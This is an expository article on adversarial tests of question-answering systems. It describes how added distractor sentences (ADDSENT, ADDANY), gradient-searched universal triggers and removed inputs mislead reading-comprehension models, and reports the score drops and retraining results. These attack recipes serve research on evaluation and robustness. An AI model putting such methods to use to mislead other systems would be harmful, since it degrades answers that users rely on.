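# Adversarial Tests of Understanding in Reading Comprehension and Semantic Parsing

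## Reading comprehension, semantic parsing and the idea of an adversarial test

Question answering is a field of natural language processing that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Two of its tasks supply the facts the system needs. In reading comprehension, the facts are in a passage of text. In semantic parsing, the system translates the question into a formal query or program, which a computer then runs, usually against a database. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, large fixed sets of questions with reference answers. On one of the best-known benchmarks, neural networks went from scoring far below humans to just below them in about a year.

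Adversarial tests check whether a system's score reflects understanding. The tester alters the passage, the question or the table in a way that should not confuse a person, then checks whether the system still answers correctly. An input chosen or altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added one irrelevant but similar-looking sentence to each passage, and the average score of sixteen published systems fell by more than half.

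### Answering from a passage

Jia and Liang used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had released the year before. It holds 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text, so every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A reader has to find the right sentence and understand that "under" gives a cause, not a place. The website disabled copy and paste and displayed a reminder for workers to use their own words, so that questions would not just repeat the text.

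The format makes answers easy to mark. It also narrows the task: because the passage always contains the answer, a system only has to pick the most likely span and never has to determine whether the passage answers the question.

Rajpurkar and colleagues used two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction:

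$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference answer is "John Elway" and the system predicts "Elway", precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2/3, or about 67 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The exact match score is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the highest F1. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

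The human score on SQuAD is calculated the same way. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question, treated the second as the human prediction and scored it against the others. This gave an exact match score of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8. Most mismatches were about how much to include, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", which also have an F1 of 67. The human score therefore measures how closely crowdworkers agree on where an answer begins and ends, rather than the limit of how well a person can read. A system might exceed it partly by learning where crowdworkers tend to begin and end their answers. The first baseline, a logistic regression over hand-designed features, reached an F1 of 51.0. Jia and Liang cite an F1 of 84.7 for the best system about a year later, and 91.2 for people.

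### Translating a question into a query

Deng, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, describe text-to-SQL as a representative semantic parsing task, in which the input is a question and the output is a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, illustrate the task with a small table of players whom Canadian Football League teams drafted.

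| Pick # | CFL Team | Player | Position | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Hamilton Tiger-Cats | Connor Healy | DB | Wilfrid Laurier |
| 28 | Calgary Stampeders | Anthony Forgone | OL | York |
| 29 | Ottawa Renegades | L.P. Ladouceur | DT | California |
| 30 | Toronto Argonauts | Frank Hoffman | DL | York |

The question is "How many CFL teams are from York College?" and the reference query, in the simplified notation of the paper, is

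`SELECT COUNT CFL Team FROM CFLDraft WHERE College = "York"`

The `WHERE` condition keeps the rows for Calgary and Toronto, and `COUNT` returns 2. The parser in this task uses the question and the schema (here, the column names) but not the cell values. It has to map "how many" to a count and "York" to a value in the College column. The question is slightly garbled, since the players come from York and the teams do not, but a person corrects this without noticing. The parser only writes the query, and the database engine runs it to find the answer.

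A semantic parser can be scored on the result its query returns or on the query itself. Execution accuracy is *N*<sub>ex</sub>/*N*, where *N* is the number of questions in the test set and *N*<sub>ex</sub> is the number of predicted queries that return the correct result when run. Logical form accuracy is *N*<sub>lf</sub>/*N*, where *N*<sub>lf</sub> is the number of predicted queries that match the reference query string for string.

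Zhong and colleagues point out that neither measure is quite right, so they report both. Execution accuracy can count a wrong query as correct, because a query that does not correspond to the question can still return the right value. In the York example, a parser that counts the Player column instead of the CFL Team column also gets 2. It would match the reference query's result on any table without blank cells, since a plain count in SQL counts filled cells, not distinct names. Logical form accuracy can reject a correct query because its conditions are in a different order from the reference. For "which males are older than 18", a query that tests age and then gender always returns the same rows as one that tests gender and then age, but only the one that follows the reference's order counts as correct.

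### How a high average can mislead

All four scores are averages over a test set, which normally comes from the same source as the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to show what can go wrong. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Such a rule is called a shortcut. It relies on a surface cue that predicts the right answer on the benchmark but not in general. A network that uses location and one that uses shape get the same score on test pictures that keep the layout, no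 matter how many of those pictures are collected.

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, found a likely shortcut in SQuAD. Their heuristic is to choose a span that is of the type the question word calls for and is close to words from the question. They give the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage lists two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates in brackets, and an earlier sentence links them to building activity. The heuristic finds the correct answer, 1688–1692, because "when" calls for a date and this is the date nearest to "St. Kazimierz Church", even though the question seems to require combining several sentences.

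They then built a simple neural system, FastQA, based on this heuristic. It marked whether each word of the passage also occurs in the question, and added a weighted version of the same cue. These features replaced the elaborate layer that compares passage and question word by word, which was the focus of most research at the time. The yes-or-no mark alone raised a basic network's F1 from 58.2 to 71.8 on SQuAD's development set. The finished FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set in December 2016, when the best single system on the leaderboard had 77.9.

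Weissenborn and colleagues also checked 50 of FastQA's correct answers and 55 of its errors by hand. The heuristic covers about 44 of the correct answers, and about 35 of the errors come directly from applying it. The errors are better evidence that FastQA used the heuristic, because a careful reader would also have given the 44 correct answers but would not have made most of the mistakes. Asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, for example, FastQA gave the date of the record high, which is the right type of answer and appears near the right words. These are small samples from one system. Because other models of the time had similar scores, Weissenborn and colleagues believed that those models mostly learned the same heuristic, but similar scores are weak evidence for that.

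### Adversarial accuracy

If an ordinary test set cannot separate the shortcut from the intended skill, the tester can build cases on which the two give different answers. Jia and Liang put this into a formula. Take a system *f* and a test set of *N* numbered examples (*p*, *q*, *a*), each with a paragraph, a question and an answer. Let *v* be the F1 between the true answer and the one that *f* predicts. Standard accuracy is the average of *v*:

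$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v\big((p_i, q_i, a_i), f\big)$$

An adversary *A* is a function that takes an example, and in some versions the system as well, and returns a new example (*p*′, *q*′, *a*′). Adversarial accuracy is the same average over the new examples:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v\big((p'_i, q'_i, a'_i), f\big)$$

One of their examples illustrates the calculation. A paragraph on Super Bowl 50 mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a strong system of the time, answered "John Elway", for an F1 of 100. The adversary then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF now answered "Jeff Dean", which shares no word with the reference answer, so its F1 on the example fell to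 0. The added sentence is a distractor, text that resembles an answer to the question but neither answers it nor contradicts the true answer.

For the adversarial score to be meaningful, Jia and Liang require the adversary's examples to be valid and close to the originals. An example is valid if a person who reads *p*′ and *q*′ would judge *a*′ to be the correct answer. If examples are invalid, a lower score may only mean that the answer key is now wrong. For instance, "Jeff Dean" would have been a defensible answer if the added sentence had put a second 38-year-old quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII. A lower score would also be expected if the examples were not close to the originals, because the tester would have set a different and perhaps harder test. Jia and Liang do not define "close", but validity can be checked directly by giving the altered examples to people.

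Adversarial accuracy is relative to a particular adversary *A*. A system that does well against one adversary may fail against another, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

### Oversensitive and overstable systems

The idea came from computer vision. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image can make a network misclassify it, and that the same change can fool a second network with different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe for such changes:

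$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's parameters and *J* the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the error. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in that pixel's direction. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up across the image's many pixels. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with *ε* at 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, although people could still read them. Research on the topic continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks identical to people.

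Validity is usually easy to ensure with images, since a change too small to see cannot turn a panda into something else. The nearest equivalent in language would be a paraphrase, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and in 2017 Jia and Liang judged reliable automatic paraphrase too hard. They instead used edits that do change the meaning. Their example pairs "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The person and the year differ, so the second sentence cannot answer a question about where Tesla moved in 1880, but a system that relies on shared words treats the two as interchangeable.

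The image classifier is oversensitive because its output changes when the meaning has not, whereas the reading system is overstable because it gives the same answer after the meaning of the text has changed. In the Super Bowl case, the system is overstable in how it matches a sentence to the question, even though its answer changes from Elway to Dean. Changing the age, the game and the man should have broken the match, but the system still matched the distractor to the question and chose it over the real evidence. A system can have both faults, and a test for one does not reveal the other.

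### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access they need. White-box attacks use the system's internals, typically its gradients, as the method of Goodfellow and colleagues does, while black-box attacks use only its outputs. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) describes the usual loop, in which the attacker changes the input, checks the output, and repeats until the system fails.

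Black-box attacks have been the more natural choice for text. Text is discrete, so a word such as "Prague" cannot be changed by a small step along the gradient, as a pixel can be made slightly brighter. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) gives this discreteness as the reason white-box attacks are hard to adapt to text. Black-box attacks differ in how much access they need. Some need the probabilities that a system assigns to its possible answers, others need only the answer itself, and one of Jia and Liang's adversaries does not query the system at all. When an attack of this last kind works, it is strong evidence, because the tester has not searched for weak spots specific to that system.

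Later testers have varied what they change, and with it what a failure would reveal:

- Adding text: can the system tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it? *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that language models still go astray when distractors fill their context.
- Withholding the question, the passage or a needed fact: does the system depend on the missing part, and can it recognise that the part is missing?
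- Asking people to write questions that defeat a model: which questions can people answer and the model not?
- Auditing a benchmark: do its labels, data splits and scoring rules support the headline score?
- Rewording a question while keeping its meaning: does the answer stay the same?
- Altering the table or its schema: does the query or the answer change when it should, and only then?

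## Adding a distracting sentence to the passage

The simplest of these changes adds one sentence to the passage and leaves the question unchanged. Jia and Liang put the sentence at the end, because at the start it would displace the topic sentence, and in the middle it might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. They devised four adversaries to produce these distractors: ADDSENT, ADDONESENT, ADDANY and ADDCOMMON.

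### How ADDSENT makes a distractor

ADDSENT uses the question to create a distracting sentence that answers a slightly different question. The sentence shares most of its words with the original question but doesn't change the correct answer. For the SQuAD question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the procedure has four steps.

1. Alter the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
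2. Invent an answer. Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and chose one fake answer by hand for each. The true answer here is a proper noun that the software does not recognise as the name of a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement. One of about 50 handwritten rules converts "What X does Y?" into "The X of [answer] does Y". The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
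4. Repair and filter. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence independently. Three others then discard any version that is ungrammatical or that conflicts with the true answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. ADDSENT runs the system under test on each and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If the program finds no word to alter or the crowdworkers approve nothing, the test uses the original passage. Some of the 1,000 test examples may therefore contain no distractor, which can only make the reported drop smaller.

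### A random sentence and a string of gibberish

ADDONESENT skips the final selection step. It adds one randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the system, so every system gets the same altered passages.

ADDANY gives up grammar and searches for any ten words that mislead the system. It needs more access than ADDSENT, because it uses the probability that the system assigns to each possible answer. For a passage *p*, a question *q* with true answer *a*, and an added string *s*, the search tries to minimise the expected F1 of system *f*:

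$$\sum_{\hat a} P_f(\hat a \mid p+s,\, q)\; F1(a, \hat a)$$

The true answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" is "Prague". Suppose a system gives this answer a probability of 0.7 and divides the rest among answers that share no word with it. The expected F1 is then 70. If a new word lowers the probability of "Prague" to 0.6, the expected F1 falls to 60, so the search keeps the word even though the system still answers "Prague". The F1 of the top answer alone would have stayed at 100, so it could not have guided the search.

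The search begins with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 randomly drawn common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever gives the lowest expected F1. It stops as soon as the system's top answer has an F1 of 0. If that hasn't happened after three passes over the string, the program starts four more random strings and searches all of them together, for up to six passes. The output is gibberish containing many of the question's words. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the strings that had misled one system and found none that contradicted the true answer.

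ADDCOMMON runs the same search using only the 1,000 most frequent words in a standard corpus of English. It leaves out the question's words to test whether a system can be misled without them.

### Sixteen systems and a group of crowdworkers

Jia and Liang developed the adversaries on two designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, using each as a single network and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. They then ran ADDSENT and ADDONESENT on twelve other published systems that they had not used during development. They tested on 1,000 questions sampled at random from SQuAD's development set. They ran ADDANY and ADDCOMMON on only the four original systems because these adversaries can require thousands of runs for one question, and some of the other systems did not expose their probabilities.

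The table gives the average F1. The two system averages for ADDONESENT are arithmetic from the individual scores.

| Adversary | Four main systems | All sixteen systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| ADDSENT | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| ADDONESENT | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| ADDANY | 6.7 | not run | not run |
| ADDCOMMON | 46.1 | not run | not run |

Scoring well on ordinary questions did little to protect a system from the distracting sentence. The ensemble version of ReasoNet had the highest ordinary score of the sixteen systems, 81.1, and fell to 39.4 under ADDSENT. Dynamic Chunk Reader started almost twelve points lower and ended at 37.8. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best under ADDSENT, at 46.2 and 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that this is because Mnemonic Reader has a layer that compares distant parts of the passage with each other, which may help it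 find all the evidence for the true answer. They did not test this by removing the layer.

The ADDCOMMON result complicates the idea that the systems only match words. Adding ten common words, not deliberately chosen to overlap with the question, lowered the four systems' scores by almost 30 points. When the same search could also use the question's words, scores fell by 69 points. Shared words therefore strongly mislead these networks, but the networks also had weaknesses with no obvious description in terms of reading.

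Three crowdworkers answered each question by copying text from the passage, and their majority answer was used for the human score. Human F1 fell by 13.1 points under ADDSENT, which seems a lot for sentences that should not confuse a person. Much of the drop comes from counting only the worst of several results. If a group of three workers gets 5% of questions wrong through ordinary slips, and five such groups answer every question independently, at least one group will be wrong on about 23% of the questions (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>), even with no distractor in the passage.

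ADDONESENT compares people and machines more fairly because it gives each group one attempt. People lost 3.4 points on it, and the sixteen systems lost 28.8. Choosing the worst sentence instead of a random one lowered scores by a further 9.7 points for people and 10.2 for the systems.

### Why the systems chose the added sentence

To isolate the effect of the distracting sentence, Jia and Liang looked at questions that a system answered exactly right without it and wrong with it. In 96.6% of these failures, the system's new answer was a span in the added sentence. When people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, only 27.3% of their new answers came from the added sentence, so most of their errors were ordinary slips.

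In 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, Jia and Liang found only one distractor that could pass as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The distractor used a different name from the question in 75 of the 100 cases, an antonym in 33, and a different number or date in 17, with some cases counted more than once. Crowdworkers had rewritten a few of the distractors more freely. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", one of them added "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the system answered "corruption".

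Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under ADDSENT, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of its failures. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes but only 11.8% of the failures. ADDSENT always changes at least one word of the question. Most words of a long question still reappear in the distractor, whereas a single change to a short question can make the distractor irrelevant. Both patterns would be expected if the system chose the sentence that best matched the question's words. Such a system would be right whenever the true sentence matched better than the distractor, so a correct answer under ADDSENT is weak evidence that the system noticed the changed name or date.

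Jia and Liang also tested whether distractors chosen to mislead one system would mislead another. The sentences that ADDSENT chose against the single BiDAF network reduced the single Match-LSTM's F1 to 32.7, compared with 39.0 for randomly chosen sentences and 27.3 for those chosen against Match-LSTM itself. Many of the same sentences evidently misled different systems. ADDANY's strings transferred less well. Those built against the single BiDAF network reduced its own F1 to 4.8 but left Match-LSTM at 58.4 and even the BiDAF ensemble at 46.4. The average of 6.7 under ADDANY thus partly reflects how extensively the program searched for weaknesses specific to each network, while the ADDSENT results are better evidence of a weakness the systems shared.

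### One trigger for every passage, and a multiple-choice test

ADDSENT and ADDANY tailor the added text to one question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a fixed string, or trigger, that misleads a system on any passage. They chose a target answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where", and surrounded it with filler words. They then used BiDAF's gradients to find replacements for the filler that would make the target answer more likely across a batch of examples, and repeated this until the search settled on a string. One result was a few punctuation marks followed by "where new york may area where they". When they put this in front of every passage with a "where" question, BiDAF answered exactly "new york" 46.7% of the time. The triggers for "who" and "when" worked about as often, and the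 one for "why" worked on 31.6% of questions. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsensical wording to the search, which updates each word separately, and notes that later methods generate the words jointly.

Because a trigger is the same for every input, it can reveal a general rule that the system follows. Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers for "who", "when" and "where" now worked every time, and the one for "why" worked 96.0% of the time. So BiDAF chose the trigger's answer because it was of the right type, and only the other words in the question had sometimes led it to choose an answer from the original passage instead. Weissenborn and colleagues had described a similar heuristic two years earlier, which was to choose a span of the right type near words from the question.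 The triggers also worked, though unevenly, on systems whose gradients the search had not used. The "where" trigger succeeded on only 9.4% of questions with QANet. The "why" trigger succeeded on 49.7% with a version of BiDAF that used different word vectors, a higher rate than on BiDAF itself with full questions.

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2021) added distracting sentences to passages with multiple-choice questions. Their benchmark, AdvRACE, is an altered version of RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese middle and high school students in which each question has four options. Their version of ADDSENT inserts two sentences at random places in the passage, each made from an altered question and one of the wrong options. For example, in one story Everett tries to persuade a Mr. Hanson to pay for a skateboard park, and an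 inserted sentence says that "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children." Si and colleagues tested BERT, a network that Google had trained on large amounts of general text, and three similar but newer networks. BERT's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. The strongest of the four, ALBERT, fell from 86.0% to 69.2%.

Professional annotators answered 50 questions from each version of the exam. They got all the original questions right and 89.8% of those with added sentences, so ALBERT's accuracy did not fall much more than theirs, though 50 questions are too few for a precise comparison. The gap between people and machines was clearer under another of AdvRACE's four attacks, which leaves the passage unchanged and replaces the wrong options with phrases from it that a question-answering system rates as likely answers. ALBERT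 scored 52.0% on this version and the annotators 95.9%. The other two attacks, swapping letters within words and replacing the wrong options with machine-written ones, lowered ALBERT's score less than this one did.

### Training on distractors

If the systems failed because they had never seen a distractor, training on some should help. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of ADDSENT, without the crowdworkers, on the SQuAD training set. They then trained BiDAF from scratch on both the original and altered examples. Its F1 under ADDSENT rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary questions fell only from 75.8 to 75.1.

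Jia and Liang then made a slightly different adversary, ADDSENTMOD, which puts the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses a different list of fake answers. For example, the fake person is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". These changes would hardly affect a reader who had learned to tell relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. But the retrained BiDAF scored 39.2 on ADDSENTMOD, compared with 34.3 for the version that had never seen a distractor. They concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject ADDSENT's usual fake answers.

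Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both of these cues. They traced the original fault to SQuAD, where most answers are in sentences built much like the question, so training rarely penalises a system for relying on the resemblance. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts each distractor at a random place and draws its fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type. They used a stronger system than Jia and Liang did, a version of BiDAF that ranked third among single systems on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. Distractors made up 20% of its training data. The table shows its F1 on ordinary questions and on four versions of the test.

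| Training data | Ordinary questions | ADDSENT (end) | Distractor at start | Distractor at random place | ADDSENTMOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With ADDSENT | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The middle row separates the two changes that ADDSENTMOD makes. Moving the distractor to the start lowered the score of the system trained on ADDSENT by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5, so position was the main cue. Wang and Bansal confirmed this by training a system with distractors only at the start of passages. It scored 79.81 when the test distractors were also at the start and 60.22 when they were at the end. After training on AddSentDiverse, the system's score hardly depended on the distractor's position or the list of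 fake answers, but its score on ordinary questions fell by about one point.

Wang and Bansal also gave the system two features for each word, marking whether a synonym or antonym of it appeared in the other text (the passage for a question word, the question for a passage word). Alone, these features raised the ADDSENT score only from 42.45 to 44.60. Combined with AddSentDiverse, they raised it to 78.91 and brought the score on ordinary questions back to 84.49. The system apparently needed both the features and training examples that made them useful. Of the 138 errors it still made on the ADDSENT test, 88 were on questions it also got wrong without the distractor. In 46, it chose an answer from the distractor, mostly where a name had changed or where the distractor was faulty and did answer the question.

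However, all of these tests are closely related. ADDSENTMOD and the other variants alter the question as ADDSENT does, and the antonym feature is drawn from WordNet, as are ADDSENT's antonyms. The results show that the system no longer depended on where a distractor was or which fake answer it contained. They do not show whether it compared the distractor with the question or had learned to recognise sentences generated by one program. Wang and Bansal state in their introduction that the method generalises to similar attacks that insert text, and in their conclusion they express this as a hope, but they tested it only on ADDSENT and its variants.

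Si and colleagues tested for this on the RACE exams. They retrained RoBERTa, one of the newer networks, with distractors inserted at random places. Its accuracy on their version of ADDSENT rose from 62.3% to 88.0%, above the 82.1% that the same network scored on the unaltered exam. Since an added distractor should not make an exam easier, Si and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a new shortcut. They built another test in which the inserted sentence joined the original question to its correct answer. The ordinary RoBERTa scored 95.8% on this test, while the retrained one scored 19.7% and a version trained on all four attacks scored 11.3%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the retrained networks must have avoided the right answer. During training, an inserted sentence that resembled the question had always contained a wrong option, and the networks had learned to reject whatever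 option such a sentence mentioned.

This result is from a different task and network, so it does not prove that Wang and Bansal's system had the same fault. It does mean that a high score after retraining should be checked with a test in which the learned cue is misleading. The number of distractors can also become a cue. *Power in Numbers* (2024) retrained a network called ELECTRA on passages with one distractor at the end, and its F1 was below 35 when the test passages had two or more. Networks trained on four or five distractors scored above 75 with anywhere from zero to five at the end, but below 40 with a single distractor at the start, which the author could not explain. Defenders often do not know which attack to expect, as *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out, and training on adversarial examples is less effective against unfamiliar ones.

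### How later systems scored

ADDSENT remained in use after 2017, so its scores can be compared across several years. Yeh and Chen (2019), in *QAInfomax*, collected the results in the first five rows of the table below and added their own for the smaller BERT. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, supplied the figures for KAR and the larger BERT. None of these systems was trained on distractors.

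| System | Ordinary questions | ADDSENT | ADDONESENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| QANet | 83.8 | 45.2 | 55.7 |
| GQA | 83.7 | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| FusionNet, ensemble | 83.6 | 51.4 | 60.7 |
| BERT, smaller version | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| KAR | 83.5 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| BERT, larger version | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |

The 2017 systems averaged 36.4. Two years later, a single network scored 61.0 on the same test. But progress on ordinary questions did not always carry over to the adversarial ones. QANet scored five points higher than Mnemonic Reader on ordinary SQuAD but slightly lower under both adversaries, although *QANet* (2018) describes the system as robust and suggests that its enlarged training data makes it so. The larger BERT was within about a point of the human F1 on ordinary questions but lost 20 points under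 ADDONESENT, compared with 3.4 for people.

KAR lost the least of the systems in the table, 23.4 points under ADDSENT and 11.2 under ADDONESENT. It uses WordNet as a source of general knowledge, but these scores don't show whether this improves its reading in general or only helps against an adversary that also uses WordNet.

Yeh and Chen tried to reduce the problem without training on distractors. They changed the training objective so that the network's representation of an answer had to carry information about the surrounding words, the question and the rest of the passage. This raised the smaller BERT's ADDSENT score from 51.0 to 54.5 and left its ordinary score almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues used a method that Goodfellow and colleagues had applied to images. They shifted the word vectors slightly in the direction that increased the error, and trained the network on these shifted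 inputs as well as the originals. BERT's ADDSENT score rose by 2.5 points, most of which they attributed to its better performance in general. The small gain makes sense because this kind of training addresses oversensitivity, whereas ADDSENT tests for overstability.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA models with 14 million and 110 million parameters. They reported exact match instead of F1, so their results are harder to compare with earlier ones. The larger model scored 85.46 on ordinary questions and 68.90 under ADDSENT. After training on data that was 20% ADDSENT examples, it scored 89.97 and 88.43, respectively. The same training raised the smaller model's ADDSENT score from 53.99 to 66.57 but lowered its score on ordinary questions from 78.16 to 62.85, so its effect seems to depend on model size.

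The score of 88.43 does not mean that the problem is solved. The network was trained and tested on sentences from the same adversary. Under the same conditions in 2017, BiDAF had jumped to 70.4 and then failed on ADDSENTMOD. The test was probably also more lenient than the original. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's breakdown covers 3,560 examples, but Jia and Liang had drawn only 1,000 questions, so it seems to count each version of a question separately instead of keeping only the worst result.

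Researchers testing large language models have mostly switched to longer distractors, in prompts or in questions that combine several facts. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), for example, four plausible fake paragraphs reduced GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0.

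## Withholding the question, the passage or a needed fact

A tester can remove something that a reader would need, such as the question, the passage or a fact the answer depends on. If the system still answers correctly, its score on the full input is no evidence that it used the removed part.

Some researchers train a new copy of the system on incomplete examples to measure how much of a benchmark a system can solve without the missing part. Others take a system already trained on complete examples and remove part of the input only at test time. This shows what that particular system relies on, although the system may behave oddly on inputs unlike any it has seen.

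In both cases, success on incomplete input shows that the benchmark did not require the full task, though the system may still be capable of it. Similarly, a student who can guess the answers to an exam without reading the passage may still read well.

### Answering without the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) retrained published systems on altered versions of five benchmarks. They withheld either the question or the passage by replacing it with a random one. When the answer had to appear in the passage, they made the replacement passage by scattering the possible answers among random words.

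In three of the benchmarks, the system fills in a missing word. In the Children's Book Test, it reads 20 sentences of a story and chooses one of ten words to complete the next sentence. In CNN, the missing word is a name in a summary of a news article, and in Who-did-What it is a person's name in the opening of a second article about the same events. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and percent accuracy for the other benchmarks.

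| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

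For verbs and prepositions, the system did slightly better without the story, probably because the rest of the sentence often determines which word fits. Who-did-What has an average of 3.5 options per question, so 52.2% without the question is well above chance. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the system had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN dataset prevents this by disguising all the names, and the full input made a much larger difference there.

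The fifth benchmark, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks on short stories that a program generates from a vocabulary of 150 words. Systems trained without the question scored above 50% on 14 of the tasks. On one task, the score was 60% without the question and 39% with it. Having the question cannot make the answer harder to determine, so the system trained on complete examples had evidently learned that task badly.

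SQuAD did best in this comparison, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed. The question-only score of 4.0 probably makes SQuAD look better than it is, because the system had to find the exact start and end of an answer in a string of random words. A benchmark can also require both the question and the passage without requiring much understanding of either. For example, the heuristic that Weissenborn and colleagues described uses both to choose a span of the right type near words from the question. Removing one input therefore reveals shortcuts that ignore that input, but not shortcuts that match the question's words to the passage.

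### Deleting the question word by word

A tester can also remove the question gradually. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did this with DrQA, a neural reading system trained on full SQuAD questions. They defined the importance of a word as the fall in the system's confidence when the word is missing:

$$\text{importance of } w = P(a \mid q) - P(a \mid q \text{ without } w)$$

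Here *q* is the question, *w* is one of its words, *a* is the system's original answer, and *P* is the probability that the system gives this answer. Their program estimated these values from gradients, deleted one of the least important words, and repeated this for as long as the answer stayed exactly the same. It tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest remaining question.

According to one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The program reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". DrQA still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across SQuAD, the shortened questions averaged 2.27 words. Crowdworkers scored 31.72 F1 on 200 of them, compared with 80.58 for another group who saw the original questions.

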